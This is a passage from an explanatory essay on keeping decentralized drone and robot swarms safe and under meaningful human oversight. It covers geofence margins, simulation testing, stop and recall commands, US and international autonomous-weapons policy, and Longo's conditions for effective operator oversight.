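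Some limits on individual robots also limit the group, however complicated its behaviour is. If no drone can leave the area, the flock can't leave it either, so the operator doesn't have to predict whether the flock will circle or travel. But a rule such as "no more than three drones over the hospital at once" depends on where the other drones are, and a drone with a broken radio can't tell whether it is the third or the fourth. The designer could make the rule safe by issuing three permits and forbidding any drone to enter without one. The permits would have to expire so that one isn't lost for good if a drone crashes while holding it.

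A boundary needs a margin because drones can't stop instantly. A drone flying at 15 metres per second that can slow by 5 metres per second each second needs 22.5 metres to stop. If its position can be wrong by 5 metres and it checks the boundary every fifth of a second, during which it flies 3 metres, it has to start braking about 30 metres before the edge. This margin works only while the position error stays within 5 metres. When interference disturbs satellite navigation, a drone can cross the boundary while its estimated position is still well inside.

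A drone's behaviour at the boundary matters as much as the boundary's location. According to Skymagic's account of the Vivid Sydney show, some drones reached the virtual boundary, shut down and fell. Shutting drones down there protects people outside the area but endangers anyone below. For a flock, turning back may be safer, but drones that turn at the edge will also turn their neighbours, and the group may end up packed along the boundary.

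Limits set in advance don't account for what the operator learns later. If the operator confines the drones to an area at 9 o'clock and a rescue team enters it at 10, those limits don't protect the team. The operator must then be able to send new limits, and drones that are out of contact will keep the old ones. Short time limits reduce this risk, since a drone that must return every twenty minutes can't follow outdated instructions for longer than that, but the drones spend more time flying back and forth.

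### Testing behaviour that nobody wrote down

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich note that unpredictable emergent behaviour makes it harder to verify a team formally and show that it is safe. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) offers one process for this, which adapts existing guidance for assuring machine-learning software and organizes the safety work around the emergent behaviour itself. Engineers define where the swarm will work and what could go wrong, turn this into safety requirements for the group's behaviour, collect data, develop the behaviour, and check it against the requirements both before and after deployment. The process sets out the evidence engineers must produce, and the paper illustrates it with a swarm of robots that runs a public cloakroom.

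For many swarms, most of that evidence has to come from simulation. If a fault occurs in one run in a thousand, engineers need 2,995 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.999²⁹⁹⁵ is just under 0.05. They then have to repeat those runs for each set of conditions. Three wind strengths, four team sizes and five starting formations make 60 combinations, which require about 180,000 runs. If a simulator takes six seconds to run a ten-minute mission, one processor would need about 300 hours and a hundred processors about three.

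That amount of computing is practical, so a team with emergent behaviour can still be tested. But more runs do not correct an inaccurate simulator. If it leaves out the effect of wet cameras, all 180,000 runs will too. Engineers also have to choose the right starting conditions. Because of collective memory, tests that always start from scattered positions could miss a pattern that the same settings can produce from other starting positions.

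Central planners need testing too, because the number of possible situations grows with every vehicle. But engineers can test a central planner as one program in one place, without allowing for every order in which messages between neighbouring vehicles might arrive. Verification is therefore a stronger argument for central control than workload is.

### Stop and recall

The last safeguard is a command to stop the team or bring it home. In a decentralized team, the command has to reach robots that may be out of range, and the operator may be able to contact only one robot directly. Kolling and colleagues describe a system of 112 robots in which a "gateway" robot received new software and passed it to the rest. If a stop command also went through the gateway, losing that robot would cut the operator off from the entire swarm.

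Even when the operator can broadcast to all the robots, a single message is unlikely to reach every one. If each of forty drones has a 90 per cent chance of receiving it, on average four will miss it, and the chance that all forty receive it is only about 1.5 per cent. Sending the message five times raises that chance to 99.96 per cent if the losses are independent. They often aren't. A drone behind a ridge, for example, will miss all five. Other drones can reach it by relaying the command from neighbour to neighbour, if one of them is in contact with both sides of the ridge.

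The drones that stop affect those that missed the command. If 36 drones hover and keep transmitting their positions, the other four may stay close, because their rules attract them to the group. Robots with failed motors held back Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm in the same way, but here the effect helps the operator. If the 36 land and switch off their radios, the remaining four become a small flock with no other drones to relay the command to them. Stopped drones should keep relaying the command until every drone has confirmed it or the operator releases them.

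Designers can also program the drones to continue only while they keep receiving permission. A drone that gets no message for a set time then stops by itself, even if it is behind a ridge. Choosing that time is difficult. Suppose the operator's station sends permission every second and each drone misses 10 per cent of the messages at random.

| Drone stops after missing | False stops in a team of 40 | Distance flown at 15 m/s before stopping |
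|---|---|---|
| 5 messages in a row | About 1.3 an hour | Up to 75 metres |
| 10 messages in a row | About one in 77,000 hours | Up to 150 metres |

The calculation that favors ten seconds ignores jamming. An enemy who can block the signal for that long can stop the entire team, which defeats one of the main reasons for decentralizing. A compromise is to require permission only for dangerous functions, so that a drone that loses contact could continue taking photographs and avoiding collisions but could not attack.

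Teams that share out tasks by auction have a different problem, because recalling a vehicle doesn't cancel its job. Suppose the operator recalls aircraft 4 because people have arrived at the site it is about to photograph from a low altitude. Aircraft 4 turns back, the site goes up for auction again, and aircraft 2 wins it and flies there. Every vehicle has worked correctly, but the recall has only delayed the low flight over people.

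The operator needs to cancel the task as well. Deleting it from the list may not be enough, since an aircraft that missed the deletion still has the site on its own list and could offer it to the others as a new task. Keeping the site on every list, marked as forbidden and with the time of the order, is safer because the newer record then replaces the old one when aircraft exchange lists. The interface should also have the operator specify whether to stop a vehicle, a task or everything, because these are different commands.

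### What official rules require

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give them feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

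The directive also covers limits set in advance. Weapons must complete their engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator, or else break off or ask for further instructions. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses communications, it must not choose and attack targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. This rule is a legal version of the compromise that lets drones continue some functions without contact, but not attacks.

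These requirements do not include a central controller, but they are harder to apply to a decentralized team than to a single missile launcher. The "status" of a flock includes its spread, its connectedness and how many drones have confirmed the last order. An operator who tries to switch off a function may succeed in only 36 of 40 drones. A display that shows "deactivated" when the command is sent, rather than when the drones confirm it, would mislead the operator when accurate feedback matters most.

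A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was due by 3 September but had not appeared by the end of that month, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Russian-language outlet RTVI. No new version has been reported since, so the January 2023 text appears to remain in force.

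Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The directive calls for human judgement over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding to launch an autonomous weapon and setting its limits.

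US targeting doctrine seems to be moving further from human approval of individual actions. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says a revision approved in April 2026 foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor. The revision also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. People tend to lose concentration when their role is to monitor.

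International rules are less settled. In September 2026, American and Russian diplomats removed several requirements from a draft UN text on autonomous weapons, including one that such systems work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, according to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. A predictability requirement would have mattered particularly for emergent behaviour, because developers would have had to show what a swarm does as a group. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Neither phrase specifies how many seconds an operator needs or what the screen has to show.

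### Being able to respond

An operator can meet every formal requirement and still be unable to do anything useful. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) examines this problem in teams of people and drone swarms responding to disasters. Longo, a researcher at Tilburg University, wrote the report for STEADFAST, a Dutch project that develops such teams for armed forces and emergency services. Longo asks whether operators can understand what is happening and respond to it meaningfully, rather than whether they stay in control.

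Longo uses four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues. The person must be able to change the outcome, have access to the relevant information, control their own actions, and have intentions that fit the role. A stop button meets only the first condition. The Patriot crews could veto a launch, but their screens did not show them enough to know when they should.

Forty drones with heat-sensitive cameras might search a flooded town on a hot afternoon, when the roofs are as warm as human bodies. The drones would miss people sitting on the roofs, but the map would still turn green to mark the area as searched. The operator could send the drones back at any time but would see no reason to. Longo recommends displays that show conflicting data and doubtful areas instead of merging them into a single score or colour. In this example, the map could show where the cameras had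 too little contrast to find anyone.

The same failure could happen with a central controller, and it might even be harder to spot because a single planner can present one tidy explanation for the whole team. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich are right that a planner with all the data can give reasons for its decisions, but those reasons help the operator only if they include the limits of its information.

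Longo also warns that oversight rules often become buttons for the operator to press. An organization that must prove human control may add a confirmation box to every decision. When something goes wrong, the records show that a person approved the decision, even if they did so out of habit. Longo uses Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the position of the operator nearest the machine, who takes the blame for faults in its design, its instructions or the organization that deployed it. This risk is high in a decentralized team, because the cause is often an interaction that no single person chose and that no display showed the operator.

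Some designers want software to adjust the team's autonomy to the operator's state, for example by measuring brain activity or heart rate and giving the swarm more freedom when the operator is overloaded. STEADFAST is exploring this. It could relieve a commander like the one in the OFFSET exercises, who was often overloaded. But it would hand decisions to the swarm when the operator understands the situation least, and the operator may not know why. Longo adds that operators could lose the skill to judge difficult cases if the software regularly takes those cases away, and that employers might use the measurements to rank staff.

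Longo thinks operators can be responsible without constant control if they can recognize good reasons to act, respond to them within their role, and answer for their decisions afterwards to people who give them fair feedback. This standard is more realistic than the real-time supervision Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich want, and a decentralized team with well-chosen limits could meet it. It is also vaguer, so an organization could claim to meet it without changing anything. Longo's report is a selective review of other people's work, and its design recommendations are working hypotheses.

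Trainers could test this standard with staged faults. During training, the software could jam one simulated drone's steering, hide a group of survivors or block a stop command to four drones, without warning the operator. The trainers would then record whether and how quickly the operator noticed, whether the response suited the cause and whether it came in time to matter. Walker's participants gave no clear sign of noticing simulated faults. An operator who also misses such faults does not have effective control of the team, whatever the interface allows them to do.
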